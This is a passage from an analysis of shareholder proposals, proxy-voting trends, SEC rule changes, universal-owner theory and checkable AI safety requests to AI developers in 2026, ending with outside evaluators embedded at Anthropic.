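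Conservative groups filed more than a third of environmental and social proposals in 2026, and most of their proposals get little support. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) reports average support of 5% for proposals from opponents of environmental and social investing, compared with 15% for other social proposals. The censorship proposal at Microsoft fits this pattern, and a larger share of such proposals lowers average support for AI proposals.

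Yet the data proposals at Alphabet and Meta also came from a conservative group, the National Legal and Policy Center. ISS backed them, and they received more support than left-leaning investors' proposals at Alphabet on misinformation, surveillance and board oversight. Investors seem to have cared more about what a proposal requested than about who filed it.

The remaining explanation, the retreat of large managers and proxy advisers, fits the timing best. Insurance Journal's *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (2026) also links lower support to the pullback by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, along with a political backlash and disappointing results from earlier campaigns. At Microsoft, Vanguard holds about 9% of the shares and BlackRock about 8%, so neither could have caused a drop of 23 points alone. Either several large investors or many smaller ones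 that follow the same advice must have changed sides.

A rough calculation suggests that the change in ISS's advice could account for most of the 11.6-point fall in support at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. Excluding conservative proposals, ISS backed 55% of environmental and social proposals in 2024 and 13% in 2025. In 2026, according to Cooley, social proposals averaged 34% support when ISS backed them and 10% when it did not. If ISS's backing caused that whole difference, the 42-point drop in the share of proposals it backed would lower average support by about 10 points.

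The true effect is probably smaller, because ISS may tend to back proposals that investors like anyway, and founders cast most of the votes at Alphabet and Meta regardless of what ISS recommends. Still, the effect is about the right size to account for the change, and no other explanation accounts for such a sudden one. Mishra also finds that support for AI proposals, apart from the few environmental ones, fell less than support for environmental and social proposals in general, so investors apparently did not turn against AI proposals in particular.

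Support can recover when a request is specific. At Digital Realty Trust, support for the water proposal, which focused on drought-prone areas, rose from 10.4% in 2025 to 22.5% in 2026.

### Proposals that were followed by action

A proposal can lead to change even if it loses or never reaches a vote. The human rights campaign at Microsoft is the most promising case on AI. A month before the December 2025 vote, the company used its *Additional Information Regarding 2025 Annual Shareholders Meeting* (2025) to announce a reporting portal and stronger human rights checks. It filed the announcement with its other voting materials, so it presumably hoped to win votes.

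Microsoft also ended a contract with an Israeli military unit that had stored mass surveillance data on Palestinians in the company's cloud. Shareholders deserve little of the credit. According to the new proposal, published by IPJC (2026), The Guardian uncovered the misuse, which Microsoft's own checks had missed. Employees had also protested. In June 2026 Microsoft published a summary of its second review, but the investors complain that it omits the method and the detailed findings.

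The 26% vote may have helped produce that summary, but so may the press coverage and the protests. Unlike the other AI proposals here, this one had the clear advantage of a documented failure that any investor could read about.

The effects of withdrawn proposals are easier to trace, because the company gives something in exchange. In 2022 an order of Catholic sisters asked Microsoft to report on whether its lobbying matched its principles on issues including AI. They withdrew the proposal after the company promised better disclosure, according to Open MIC's *Microsoft Pledges to Improve Lobbying Disclosures in Agreement with Investors* (2022). The promise required little of Microsoft and concerned lobbying more than AI.

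Hedge funds obtained much larger changes in 2026 by asking companies to use more AI. Westcott reports that Starboard Value pressed the travel site TripAdvisor to deploy AI faster to cut costs, and won four of ten board seats in a settlement. Irenic Capital Management made a similar demand of Snap, the maker of Snapchat. In April Snap announced that it would lay off 16% of its full-time staff and adopt AI more quickly, though it may have planned to do so anyway. No AI proposal from a religious order or a climate investor has come close to producing four board seats, but the hedge funds were offering other shareholders higher profits.

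### How companies keep proposals off the ballot

Rule 14a-8 requires a company to include a qualifying proposal in its proxy statement, but also lists grounds for excluding one. The most important ground for AI proposals is "ordinary business", which protects management's day-to-day decisions. Companies often argue that a proposal micromanages them by being too prescriptive about how they do something. A proposal that a developer spend a fixed share of its computing power on safety research would invite that objection, which may be one reason nobody seems to have tried it.

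A company can also leave out a proposal if a recent one on the same subject got too few votes. This applies if the subject was put to a vote within the past five years, most recently within the past three. A proposal needs 5% support on its first vote, 15% on its second and 25% on any later vote. The data proposals at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have each been voted on at least twice and got less than 15% the last time, so all three companies could leave out a repeat. Support for Amazon's data centre proposal is above 15%, but well below the 25% it would need from a third vote on.

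Until recently, a company that wanted to leave out a shareholder proposal asked SEC staff for a "no-action" letter. In granting one, staff agreed that the company had a legal basis for leaving the proposal out and said they would not recommend enforcement. If staff disagreed, the company usually printed the proposal. In February 2025, staff withdrew earlier guidance that had favoured shareholders on the ordinary business test.

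On November 17, 2025, SEC staff largely stopped giving views on whether companies could exclude shareholder proposals. They cited a shortage of resources after that autumn's government shutdown and the amount of guidance already available. Companies still had to notify the SEC and the proposer of an exclusion, but staff would give a view only on whether a proposal was improper under state law. Staff did send 158 letters by June 2026 saying that they would not object, but on Amazon's exclusions, for example, they relied solely on the company's own lawyers, according to Minerva Analytics. Cooley reports that the staff have since decided to stop responding entirely.

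Even with this freedom, companies left out 22% of all proposals in the first half of 2026, compared with 24% in 2025, by Westcott's count. The threat of lawsuits probably deterred some companies. Six proposers sued. AT&T and PepsiCo settled by printing the proposals, and Axon Enterprise agreed to the disclosure that its shareholder wanted. A federal court in Massachusetts ordered BJ's Wholesale Club, a retailer, to print a proposal on deforestation from New York State's pension fund. A court in Washington let Chubb and UnitedHealth leave out the proposals they had received.

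None of the six cases concerned AI. They suggest that a proposer who can pay for lawyers has a reasonable chance in court, but a small religious order may not want to spend more on a case than its shares are worth.

### Amazon's seven exclusions

Amazon was the exception to this restraint. It sought to exclude seven of the 13 proposals planned for its 2026 meeting, and none of the seven went to a vote. They covered AI, diversity, lobbying, plastics, immigration and workers' rights, and came from both sides of American politics.

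In 2025, when SEC staff still reviewed requests to exclude shareholder proposals, Amazon tried to exclude 12. Staff agreed on five, proposers withdrew three, and the other four reached the ballot. At that rate, two or three of the seven proposals would have reached the 2026 ballot.

At least one of the seven touched on severe harm from AI. It asked about Amazon's sale of AI services to Israel and to the US Department of Homeland Security. Amazon's lawyer argued that shareholders had given too little support to a similar proposal in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Block Investor Vote on AI Services for Israel, DHS*. The SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, described the responsible AI proposal as new. SEC staff used to settle disputes over whether two proposals covered the same subject.

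Amazon told a human rights group that it had followed the same process as in earlier years, sought withdrawals where possible, and checked SEC rules and court decisions before excluding any proposal (Business and Human Rights Centre, *Amazon.com responded to 'Retreat or respect?' report*, 2026). That may be true, but companies will naturally win more of these disputes when they decide them themselves.

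In April 2026 SOC, Oxfam America and three other groups urged shareholders to vote against four Amazon directors, including the AI researcher Andrew Ng, over the exclusions, as Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Investors Call For Director Removals Over Proposals* (2026) reported. All four had ISS's support and won re-election with between 90% and 94% of the vote. Other boards can reasonably conclude that large investors will not punish a company for excluding an AI proposal.

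### The plan to rescind Rule 14a-8

On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, the federal rule on shareholder proposals. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) argues that the rule exceeds the SEC's powers. Section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets the SEC regulate how companies ask shareholders for their votes. SEC chairman Paul Atkins had already said that the Act is meant to govern disclosure. On that reading, the SEC may decide what a company must tell shareholders before a vote, but state law and the company's own rules determine what they can vote on.

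One reply is that disclosure and access are hard to separate, because shareholders are badly informed if a company asks for their votes without mentioning a question it knows someone will raise at the meeting. The SEC also kept some version of the rule for 84 years, which does not prove that it had the power to do so but suggests that its new reading is not obvious.

The policy argument is mostly about cost. The SEC estimates that companies would save $39.6 million a year, or about $49,000 per proposal. Supporters of the change also complain, with some justification, that a few people file many of the proposals. John Chevedden, a private investor, filed more than 260 of the 714 proposals that Westcott counted in the first half of 2026.

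Opponents of the rule include the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large pension funds, and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility. According to *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026), they object that the SEC put no dollar value on any of the rule's benefits. McRitchie, who files many proposals himself, cites research that links a winning governance proposal with a 1.3% rise in the share price. At any large company, that rise would be worth far more than $49,000. But we can learn little from this about AI proposals, since none has won. Any value they have must come from drawing attention to a risk or getting a company to negotiate, and nobody has measured that.

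Comments on the SEC's plan closed on November 20. By December 1 the SEC had not held a final vote, but it could do so before the 2027 season. McRitchie wants Congress to press the SEC to withdraw the plan. If the SEC adopts it, McRitchie wants Congress to overturn it or put the right to file proposals into federal law. A court challenge also seems likely.

If the rule is repealed, shareholders will still vote on directors, and under many companies' bylaws they could still raise a proposal at the meeting itself. But the company would not have to print the proposal. The SEC also wants to let management vote on such a proposal on behalf of every shareholder who returns the company's voting card without ticking a box to withhold that power, which would leave the proposal almost no chance of passing.

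Suppose holders of 80% of a company's shares return their proxy cards, and holders of one in ten of those shares tick the box that denies management discretion to vote on matters not listed on the card. If an investor then proposes an outside audit of the company's AI models at the meeting, management could vote 72% of all the shares against it, although the holders of those shares had expressed no view on the audit.

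The investor could avoid this by sending out its own voting card, but it would then have to contact shareholders and pay the costs itself, instead of using a page in a document the company already sends. Even the threat of doing so can work. Trillium, an investment firm, threatened BJ's with a contest of this kind over emissions, in which it would put forward only proposals and no rival directors. The company then put the emissions proposal on its own ballot.

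State law would matter much more than it does now. Texas companies that adopt the state's ownership minimum for proposals can also require proposers to have held the stock for six months and to solicit holders of at least 67% of the shares. Dell adopted these terms after shareholders approved its move to Texas in June 2026. Elsewhere, shareholders' ability to make proposals would often depend on the company's bylaws, which many boards can change without a shareholder vote.

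Some companies may choose to keep the present system. Holloway (2026) reports in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* that Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through that year. The agreement settled a proposal from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group that has filed similar ones at Procter & Gamble and Oracle, according to Mr. CorpGov (2026) in *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*. It also protects the process that Catholic sisters use to question Microsoft about AI.

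Boards that cut back shareholders' rights take some risk. Several Texas companies, without asking shareholders, set a 3% threshold for lawsuits against directors. In 2026 the governance committee chairs at two of them, Service Corp International and Southwest Airlines, drew 57% and 39% opposition. Large investors evidently care more about their own rights than about Amazon's treatment of an AI proposal. The founders of Alphabet and Meta, though, can re-elect any director they like, so those boards could drop AI proposals without risking their seats.

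## Do diversified shareholders have a reason to pay for AI safety?

Large diversified investors should be the shareholders most willing to pay for AI safety. If a developer caused a disaster that damaged the whole economy, an investor with shares in every listed company would lose far more on its other holdings than on the developer. It should therefore accept lower profits from the developer in return for a lower risk of disaster. This reasoning, known as the universal owner argument, is fairly sound in theory, especially for pension and sovereign funds, but there is little sign of it in how investors have voted so far.

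### From oil companies and banks to AI

Legal scholars developed the argument mostly for climate change. In *Externalities and the Common Owner*, Condon (2021) argues that a diversified investor should want a company to stop harming others whenever the investor's share of the cost is smaller than the benefit to its whole portfolio.

Condon uses BlackRock's stakes in Chevron and ExxonMobil as an example. If BlackRock forced both companies to cut their emissions by 40%, and their shares fell by 20%, it would lose $6.3 billion. Using a standard model of the economics of climate change, Condon estimates that BlackRock would also avoid $9.7 billion of climate damage to its portfolio, for a net gain of $3.4 billion. Condon acknowledges that this is oversimplified. The estimate leaves out how other oil producers would respond. If they replaced more than about a third of the emissions cut, and BlackRock's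 loss stayed the same, the net gain would disappear.

In *Systematic Stewardship*, Gordon (2022) uses portfolio theory to argue that index funds should concentrate on "systematic" risks, which hit most companies at once. Diversification doesn't protect investors against these risks. It does protect them against trouble at one company, such as a failed product, so improving a single company does little for an index fund. If activists press a very large bank to take more risk, for example, an index fund should consider siding with the bank's managers, even if the activists' plan would raise the bank's expected profits. The 2007–09 financial crisis showed how much a bank's failure can cost shareholders in other companies.

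An AI developer is more like the bank than the oil company, because one developer's mistake could conceivably do enormous damage by itself, while no single oil company's emissions make much difference to the climate. An investor who believes in this danger therefore has a stronger case for pressing an individual company on AI than on climate.

### The arithmetic of a $10 billion safety measure

This example uses invented numbers to show how much diversification matters. A safety measure would cost an AI developer $10 billion and reduce the chance of an event that would wipe out a fifth of the value of all shares. The developer is worth $2 trillion, and the whole stock market, including the developer, is worth $120 trillion.

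The measure is worthwhile for an investor if the fall in probability, multiplied by the investor's loss in the event, is greater than the investor's share of the cost. For the market as a whole, the loss would be a fifth of $120 trillion, or $24 trillion, so a $10 billion measure is worthwhile if it lowers the probability by more than about 0.04 percentage points. For someone who owns only the developer, the loss would be a fifth of $2 trillion, or $400 billion, so the probability would have to fall by more than 2.5 points.

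Whether an investor gains from paying for safety depends on how much it owns besides the developer. The size of its share makes no difference, because an investor with 1% of everything bears 1% of both the cost and the loss. Each investor in the table owns 1% of the developer, so each bears $100 million of the cost.

| Investor | Portfolio | Loss if the event happens | Fall in probability needed to break even |
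|---|---|---|---|
| Owns 1% of the whole market | $1.2 trillion | $240 billion | 0.04 points |
| Technology fund with a fifth of its money in the developer | $100 billion | $20 billion | 0.5 points |
| Owns only the developer | $20 billion | $4 billion | 2.5 points |

If the measure lowered the probability from 1% to 0.9%, the first investor would avoid an expected loss of $240 million, for a net gain of $140 million. The technology fund would have a net loss of $80 million, and the investor that owned only the developer would lose $96 million.

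The weak point in this arithmetic is the probability. Nobody can measure the difference between a 1% and a 0.9% chance of an AI disaster, and informed people disagree about such risks by much more than that. An investor can therefore justify either paying for safety or doing nothing by choosing a probability that fits how seriously it already takes the danger.

### Rivals, suppliers and other funds

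*The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita, 2023) is the most thorough critique of the argument. "Portfolio primacy" is Tallarita's term for maximising the value of a whole portfolio, even at the expense of some companies in it. The article is about climate, but most of its objections apply to AI with some adjustment.

One objection is that a large asset manager runs many funds, and they don't all gain when the market does. Tallarita simulated an emissions cut that would take $1 trillion off the value of oil companies and add $1.2 trillion to that of all other companies. State Street's main S&P 500 fund, worth $411.5 billion, would gain $2.6 billion, but its energy fund, worth only $25.3 billion, would lose $4.2 billion. The smaller fund would lose more than the larger one gained because the losses would fall on a few hundred oil companies, while thousands of others would share the gains.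 BlackRock's and Vanguard's funds would gain overall, but State Street's combined funds would lose, even though the market as a whole would gain $200 billion.

The technology fund in the table has the same problem. If a manager ran it alongside a whole-market fund, supporting the safety measure would help the whole-market fund's clients and hurt the technology fund's. The manager could vote each fund's shares differently, but, as Tallarita points out, one central team usually decides how the whole firm votes, and clients of the technology fund can take their money elsewhere if they dislike the result.

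This objection is much weaker for pension funds. Condon notes that a pension fund pays all its members from a single pool of assets, so they are all equally diversified. In a response to Condon, Andrus and Simpson recount that the California Public Employees' Retirement System, the largest US public pension fund, co-founded and convened the investor coalition Climate Action 100+. This fits the idea that owners without the conflict are more willing to act, though one fund is too few to test it.

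Delaying a model could also reduce orders for chips and data centres, in which case a diversified investor would lose money on the suppliers too. A further $20 billion of losses at suppliers would raise the whole-market investor's break-even point from 0.04 to about 0.13 points. This is a concern for a fund like Norway's, which has large holdings in Nvidia and Microsoft.

A bigger difficulty is that rivals may offset one company's restraint. In a 2023 reply to critics, also titled *Systematic Stewardship*, Gordon discusses the objection that if ExxonMobil pumped less oil, a producer such as Saudi Arabia's Aramco could pump more. Investors would then lose money on Exxon without any benefit to the climate. Gordon accepts that this gives a diversified investor little reason to support such a cut, unless it is part of a political strategy to bring about government limits.

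For AI, the result depends on whether the investor also owns the competing developers. Suppose customers take $8 billion of the $10 billion to competitors, whose faster work cancels four fifths of the safety gain. If the whole-market investor owns those competitors, its cost and benefit both fall by four fifths, so the break-even point stays at 0.04 points. If the competitors are private companies or state-backed foreign ones, the investor gets nothing back and the break-even point rises to about 0.2 points. The second case is at least partly realistic, because OpenAI is still private and some of the strongest competitors are Chinese.

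The objection is weaker for measures that don't slow a developer down. For instance, better protection against model theft costs money but gives rivals no obvious advantage.

For oil, Condon proposes that investors press many companies at once, since these investors all own much the same portfolio. But if shareholders persuaded several AI developers to hold back their products together, they could face the kind of antitrust claim that Texas and other states have brought over coal. Condon also worries about giving investors this power, because they could use their shared ownership to push prices up, and because asset managers are unelected.

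A universal owner therefore has a better reason to support regulation than to ask one developer to slow down alone. A rule that bound every developer would remove most of the problem with rivals, and NBIM has backed comprehensive AI rules for broadly this reason. Tallarita fears that faith in shareholders could weaken public support for regulation, but cites mixed evidence. In one experiment, conservatives and moderates who read about companies' climate initiatives became more supportive of cutting carbon in general but less supportive of some regulations.

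### Losses that share prices miss

Tallarita also objects that investors care too little about the distant future. Suppose a climate measure would prevent $1 trillion of damage in 2100. An index fund that owned 1% of the economy would pay between $1 billion and $2 billion for it in 2023 at the 2% to 3% discount rates that many economists favour for public policy. At 7%, a typical return on shares, it would pay at most $55 million.

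This objection is much weaker for AI because the danger may be close. If the event in the example happened in ten years and still cost $24 trillion, a 7% discount rate would halve the loss in today's money and double the break-even point to about 0.08 percentage points. This overstates the effect of discounting, because the market would probably have grown by then and losing a fifth of it would cost more than $24 trillion.

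A more serious problem is that a portfolio contains only shares. Tallarita points out that index funds bear the damage that climate change does to large companies but not the damage to small firms or to people. The funds are also weighted towards rich countries. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's population but produced only 8% of the revenues of the companies in BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds. An AI system that helped criminals defraud millions of poor people might hardly affect those funds. If AI replaced workers and raised profits, the funds would gain.

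For the very worst outcomes, the value of a portfolio greatly understates the loss. If AI killed everyone, the whole-market investor would lose its entire portfolio, which is only five times the loss in the example. Even counting only that financial loss, the safety measure would be worth its $10 billion cost if it lowered the chance of extinction by just 0.008 percentage points.

But share prices give investors little reason to do that calculation. A trader who correctly bets on human extinction could never collect, so traders have little incentive to push prices down as that risk grows, or up when a developer reduces it. An investor that judges its decisions by share prices would see the $10 billion cost immediately but might never see the benefit.

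Something similar may be true of lesser disasters. Tallarita notes that if the market underestimates climate risk, funds have even less incentive to press for emissions cuts, and cites a survey in which most investment managers thought the market underestimated it. Managers' fees already give them only a weak incentive to press for cuts.

### May directors serve the whole portfolio?

Even if most shareholders wanted a developer to put the whole market first, its directors might reply that they work for one company. McRitchie tested this in court by suing Mark Zuckerberg and other leaders of Meta. He argued that because most of Meta's shareholders were diversified, its directors had to consider the harm Meta did to those shareholders' other investments. He also argued that the directors had a conflict of interest because much of their wealth was in Meta.

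The Delaware judge rejected both arguments, holding that directors owe duties to their company's shareholders as investors in that particular company (Laster, 2024). He added that Delaware would struggle to impose a wider duty because companies that objected could incorporate in another state.

Directors may still choose to do what the court would not require. Gordon argues in *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) that courts leave boards wide discretion to avoid harming others, including harm that diversified shareholders especially want to avoid. Boards already follow these shareholders' preferences on many matters. For instance, they adopt standard governance rules even when they think a different arrangement would suit their company better.

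Gordon also relies on a 1971 case about Sinclair Oil, whose Venezuelan subsidiary paid such large dividends that it could not pursue its own opportunities. Sinclair used its share of the money elsewhere. The court allowed the dividends because every shareholder received the same amount per share. Gordon argues that if directors may accommodate a controlling shareholder's other investments, they may also accommodate those of a diversified majority. Kahan and Rock, the law professors who defended index managers' incentives, disagree and think directors should focus on their own company.

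An AI developer's board can often avoid this dispute. A disaster that destroyed a fifth of all share values would also hurt the developer, probably more than most companies, so directors could defend a safety measure as protection for their own business. Gordon makes the same point about a climate catastrophe large enough to ruin the company that helped cause it. Directors of Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, have even more discretion.

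Control of the votes is the greater obstacle. Tallarita estimates that companies in which insiders own more than 5% of the shares make up two thirds of a broad index of oil, gas and coal companies, and argues that index funds have little influence over such companies. Founders have much firmer control of Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic. A founder whose fortune is nearly all in one developer is also close to the bottom row of the table, and so has a financial reason to pay only if the risk falls by about 2.5 points. Founders may have other reasons to care about a disaster, but diversified shareholders cannot vote them out if they don't.

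### Which way do shareholders push?

*Do Universal Owners Vote to Curb Negative Corporate Externalities* examined how 213 US fund families voted on 13,108 shareholder resolutions between 2013 and 2016. Highly diversified, patient fund families were less likely than otherwise similar ones to support resolutions on the harm that companies do to others. This is the opposite of what one would expect if diversification made investors care about harm to the rest of the economy. Support was higher in families with a larger proportion of socially responsible funds, so the kind of fund clients had chosen seems to have mattered more than how widely the family invested.

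Voting records may not reflect private pressure on companies, and Tallarita cites early evidence that companies' carbon emissions fell after BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street increased their stakes. But this correlation does not show that the three managers asked for the cuts. BlackRock now rejects the role of universal owner.

The clearest demands for costly action on AI in 2026 came from the hedge funds at TripAdvisor and Snap, which wanted the companies to use more AI, sooner. Those companies use AI rather than develop the leading models, so the cases are better evidence of what investors reward than of pressure on developers. Investors also helped bring back OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, although that dispute was not about safety. There is no comparable case of shareholders pressing a leading developer to give up revenue for safety.

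Anthropic's listing in November 2026 is the best recent evidence of how investors regard a developer's safety commitments. In its registration statement, Anthropic disclosed its public mission and buyers' lack of control. The shares still rose sharply on the first day, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic surges in market debut after biggest IPO on record* (2026), so a stated commitment to safety did not deter investors.

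That supports the universal owner argument less than it may seem to, because buyers may have thought that the commitments would cost little or that a reputation for safety would attract business customers. They may also have expected Anthropic to relax the commitments if they became expensive. In *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, McQue (2026) reports critics' view that the listing will test the company's promise to put safety ahead of commercial success. Similarly, in Frazier's podcast *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (2026), Tallarita discussed what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts with profit.

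Investors can still put pressure on founders who hold a majority of the votes, because the founders' companies need money. The Associated Press notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division have all lost more than they have made, because AI is so expensive to build. A company in that position may have to sell more shares, and if investors sold whenever it delayed a model, the lower share price would make it harder to raise money.

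Share prices cannot yet show how strong that pressure is. OpenAI is not listed, and Anthropic had been listed for only about two weeks by early December 2026. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have large businesses besides their AI models, so the effect of one release on their shares is hard to isolate. A fall in a company's share price after it delayed a release would also be ambiguous, since investors might be reacting to lost revenue or to a sign that the model doesn't work well.

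On balance, financial pressure on developers probably favours speed. Diversified shareholders could still help at Microsoft or Amazon, where no founder controls the vote. If a hedge fund ran candidates for the board on a promise to cut safety spending, the index managers could vote for the existing directors, much as Gordon suggests for the bank. This would require much less of them than running their own campaign, because they would only be supporting a board already willing to pay for safety.

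### What the law lets a fund do

In Britain, the United States and probably Japan, a pension fund may accept lower returns at one company if it reasonably expects its whole portfolio to gain. It has much less freedom to give up overall returns to benefit society.

The leading British guidance on pension trustees is a 2014 report by the Law Commission, the body that reviews the law of England and Wales. Savva notes that regulators broadly endorsed it. Under the report, trustees may act on environmental, social and governance matters that are financially material to the fund. For other concerns, they should have good reason to think that members share the concern, and the decision should not risk significant financial harm to the fund. The scheme's rules or members' consent can give trustees more freedom.

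Under that test, trustees who support the $10 billion measure because they expect it to benefit their other holdings are acting on financial grounds. They should be able to show how they reached that view, because a vague belief that AI is dangerous might count as a concern of the second kind. The 2026 code's narrower definition of stewardship fits this approach.

Japanese law requires the Government Pension Investment Fund (GPIF) to invest pension reserves solely for the benefit of the people insured, safely and efficiently over the long term. That rules out sacrificing returns for an unrelated public purpose, but it appears to leave room for improving the market on which those returns depend. According to Tallarita, GPIF's head said in November 2017 that its returns depended mainly on the whole market, not on individual companies, so the fund planned to hire social and environmental experts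 to help raise the market's return. Outside managers cast GPIF's votes, so the fund would have to persuade them to apply the same reasoning to AI.

Condon notes that shareholders in the United States have no general duty to vote for whatever is best for the company. Funds are limited instead by their duties to their own investors. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act requires private-sector pension plans to act for the exclusive benefit of their members, and recent administrations have differed over how strictly to apply this requirement. Gordon argues that reducing systematic risk meets even a strict version, because it improves members' returns relative to the risk they take. Condon goes further and suggests that a pension fund's duties may require this kind of stewardship. But the law is not settled, and Coffee (2021) expected a controversy over whether fiduciaries may base decisions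 on their effects across the whole portfolio.

US mutual funds have less room to act on portfolio-wide interests because the law requires managers to run each fund for its own investors. Tallarita argues in *Fiduciary Deadlock* that the duties of fund managers, company directors and controlling shareholders conflict when anyone tries to put the portfolio ahead of a company. A manager that strictly followed its duty to each fund might have to vote its whole-market fund's shares for a safety measure and its technology fund's shares against it.

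## What could shareholders ask a developer to do on safety, and how could they check?

A fund pressing a developer on safety needs a request it can check. "Invest more in safety" is a poor choice because the company could agree and nobody outside could tell whether anything had changed. It is easier to check whether a company has published a document, undergone outside testing or made a named director responsible for safety, although a company can do some of these things without becoming any safer.

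### Why safety spending is hard to measure

No accounting standard defines safety spending. US companies report their total spending on research and development but don't have to divide it by purpose, so each developer can decide what counts as safety. Anthropic's prospectus says leading AI companies "must invest in safety and alignment" (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*), but that statement doesn't commit Anthropic to spending a specific amount.

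Even a published amount can be hard to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation of AI. For Anthropic, that averages at least $200 million a year. Mowshowitz gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, so $200 million would be about 0.3% of annual revenue at that rate, but an investor has no way to tell whether that is enough.

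Much safety work also improves the product. If a developer trains its model to follow instructions more reliably, the model becomes more useful to customers and less likely to do something harmful. The company could honestly count the whole cost as safety spending, or none of it. Safety test scores can also be hard to interpret. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks (standard tests) with their general abilities. Many of the safety scores closely tracked general ability and the computing power used in training, so a developer could show investors better safety scores just by building a more powerful model.

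Headcount is also becoming a less useful measure of safety work. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A safety team of constant size might therefore do far more work than before, or far less if the company gave the team's computing power to other teams.

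A budget doesn't show the sales a developer gives up when it holds back a model for safety reasons. If a developer with Anthropic's revenue lost 5% of a quarter's sales this way, that would be $840 million, more than four times the yearly sum in the Accenture plan, but its accounts would show only lower revenue. A spending target would give the developer credit for hiring researchers but not for holding back the model.

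### Six requests an outsider could check

The table covers Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

| Request | Listed developers that do it | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety framework with stated thresholds | All six | The frameworks on the companies' websites |
| Outside evaluation with a right to publish | Anthropic; Alphabet and Meta in one pilot | The evaluator's own reports |
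| Public incident reports | Anthropic, for some incidents | Its prospectus |
| Board responsibility for safety | Microsoft and Meta, through a board committee | The committee's charter |
| Executive pay that depends on safety | No known case for AI; Microsoft for cybersecurity | The annual voting papers |
| The share of staff or computing power that goes to safety | No known case | No document yet |

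A threshold is a level of ability at which a developer promises extra safeguards, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. A framework's weakness is that the company can rewrite it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped a binding promise to pause development if its safeguards did not keep up with its models, and introduced a safety roadmap and regular risk reports.

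The research organisation GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't follow. But GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* warns that other developers may use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and that the new documents still rest largely on self-reporting. An investor who asks for a framework should therefore also ask the company to explain every change to a threshold, and keep old versions of the framework.

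Microsoft is the nearest precedent for tying executive pay to safety. After serious security failures, it made part of its top executives' bonuses depend on their cybersecurity work, starting in its 2025 fiscal year. An AI developer could similarly withhold a bonus from executives who released a model before finishing the tests its framework requires. Shareholders could look for that condition in the voting papers, but they would need an outside evaluator to confirm that the tests took place.

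Shareholders could ask a developer to commit a share of its computing power to safety work, but such a promise can easily fail. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that it had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. An outside evaluator might have caught this early. The request would still need a fixed definition of safety work, and investors would learn more from how the share changed from year to year than from its level.

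### What state laws make public

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to justify significant changes to it within 30 days. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising their assessment of catastrophic risk and the role of any outside evaluators. The state can fine a developer that misleads the public about such risks, which makes these reports more reliable than a voluntary statement of principles.

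Investors learn much less about incidents. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the state's public records law does not give outsiders access to those reports. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary without company names. A fund may learn that several incidents occurred without knowing whether any happened at a company whose shares it holds. The fund could ask each company to publish its reports with the dangerous details removed, which would take little extra work because the reports already exist.

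From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so bad publicity or an investor lawsuit would probably worry a developer more than the fine.

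Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The audits would give investors a check that doesn't rely on a company's goodwill, though how useful they are to investors will depend on how much of the auditors' findings becomes public.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. METR takes no payment for its assessments but accepts access and free use of models, as it explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

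Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions. METR may disclose that Anthropic removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it.

A study that METR published in November was a hard test of these terms. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on headcount and training compute. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses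 that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

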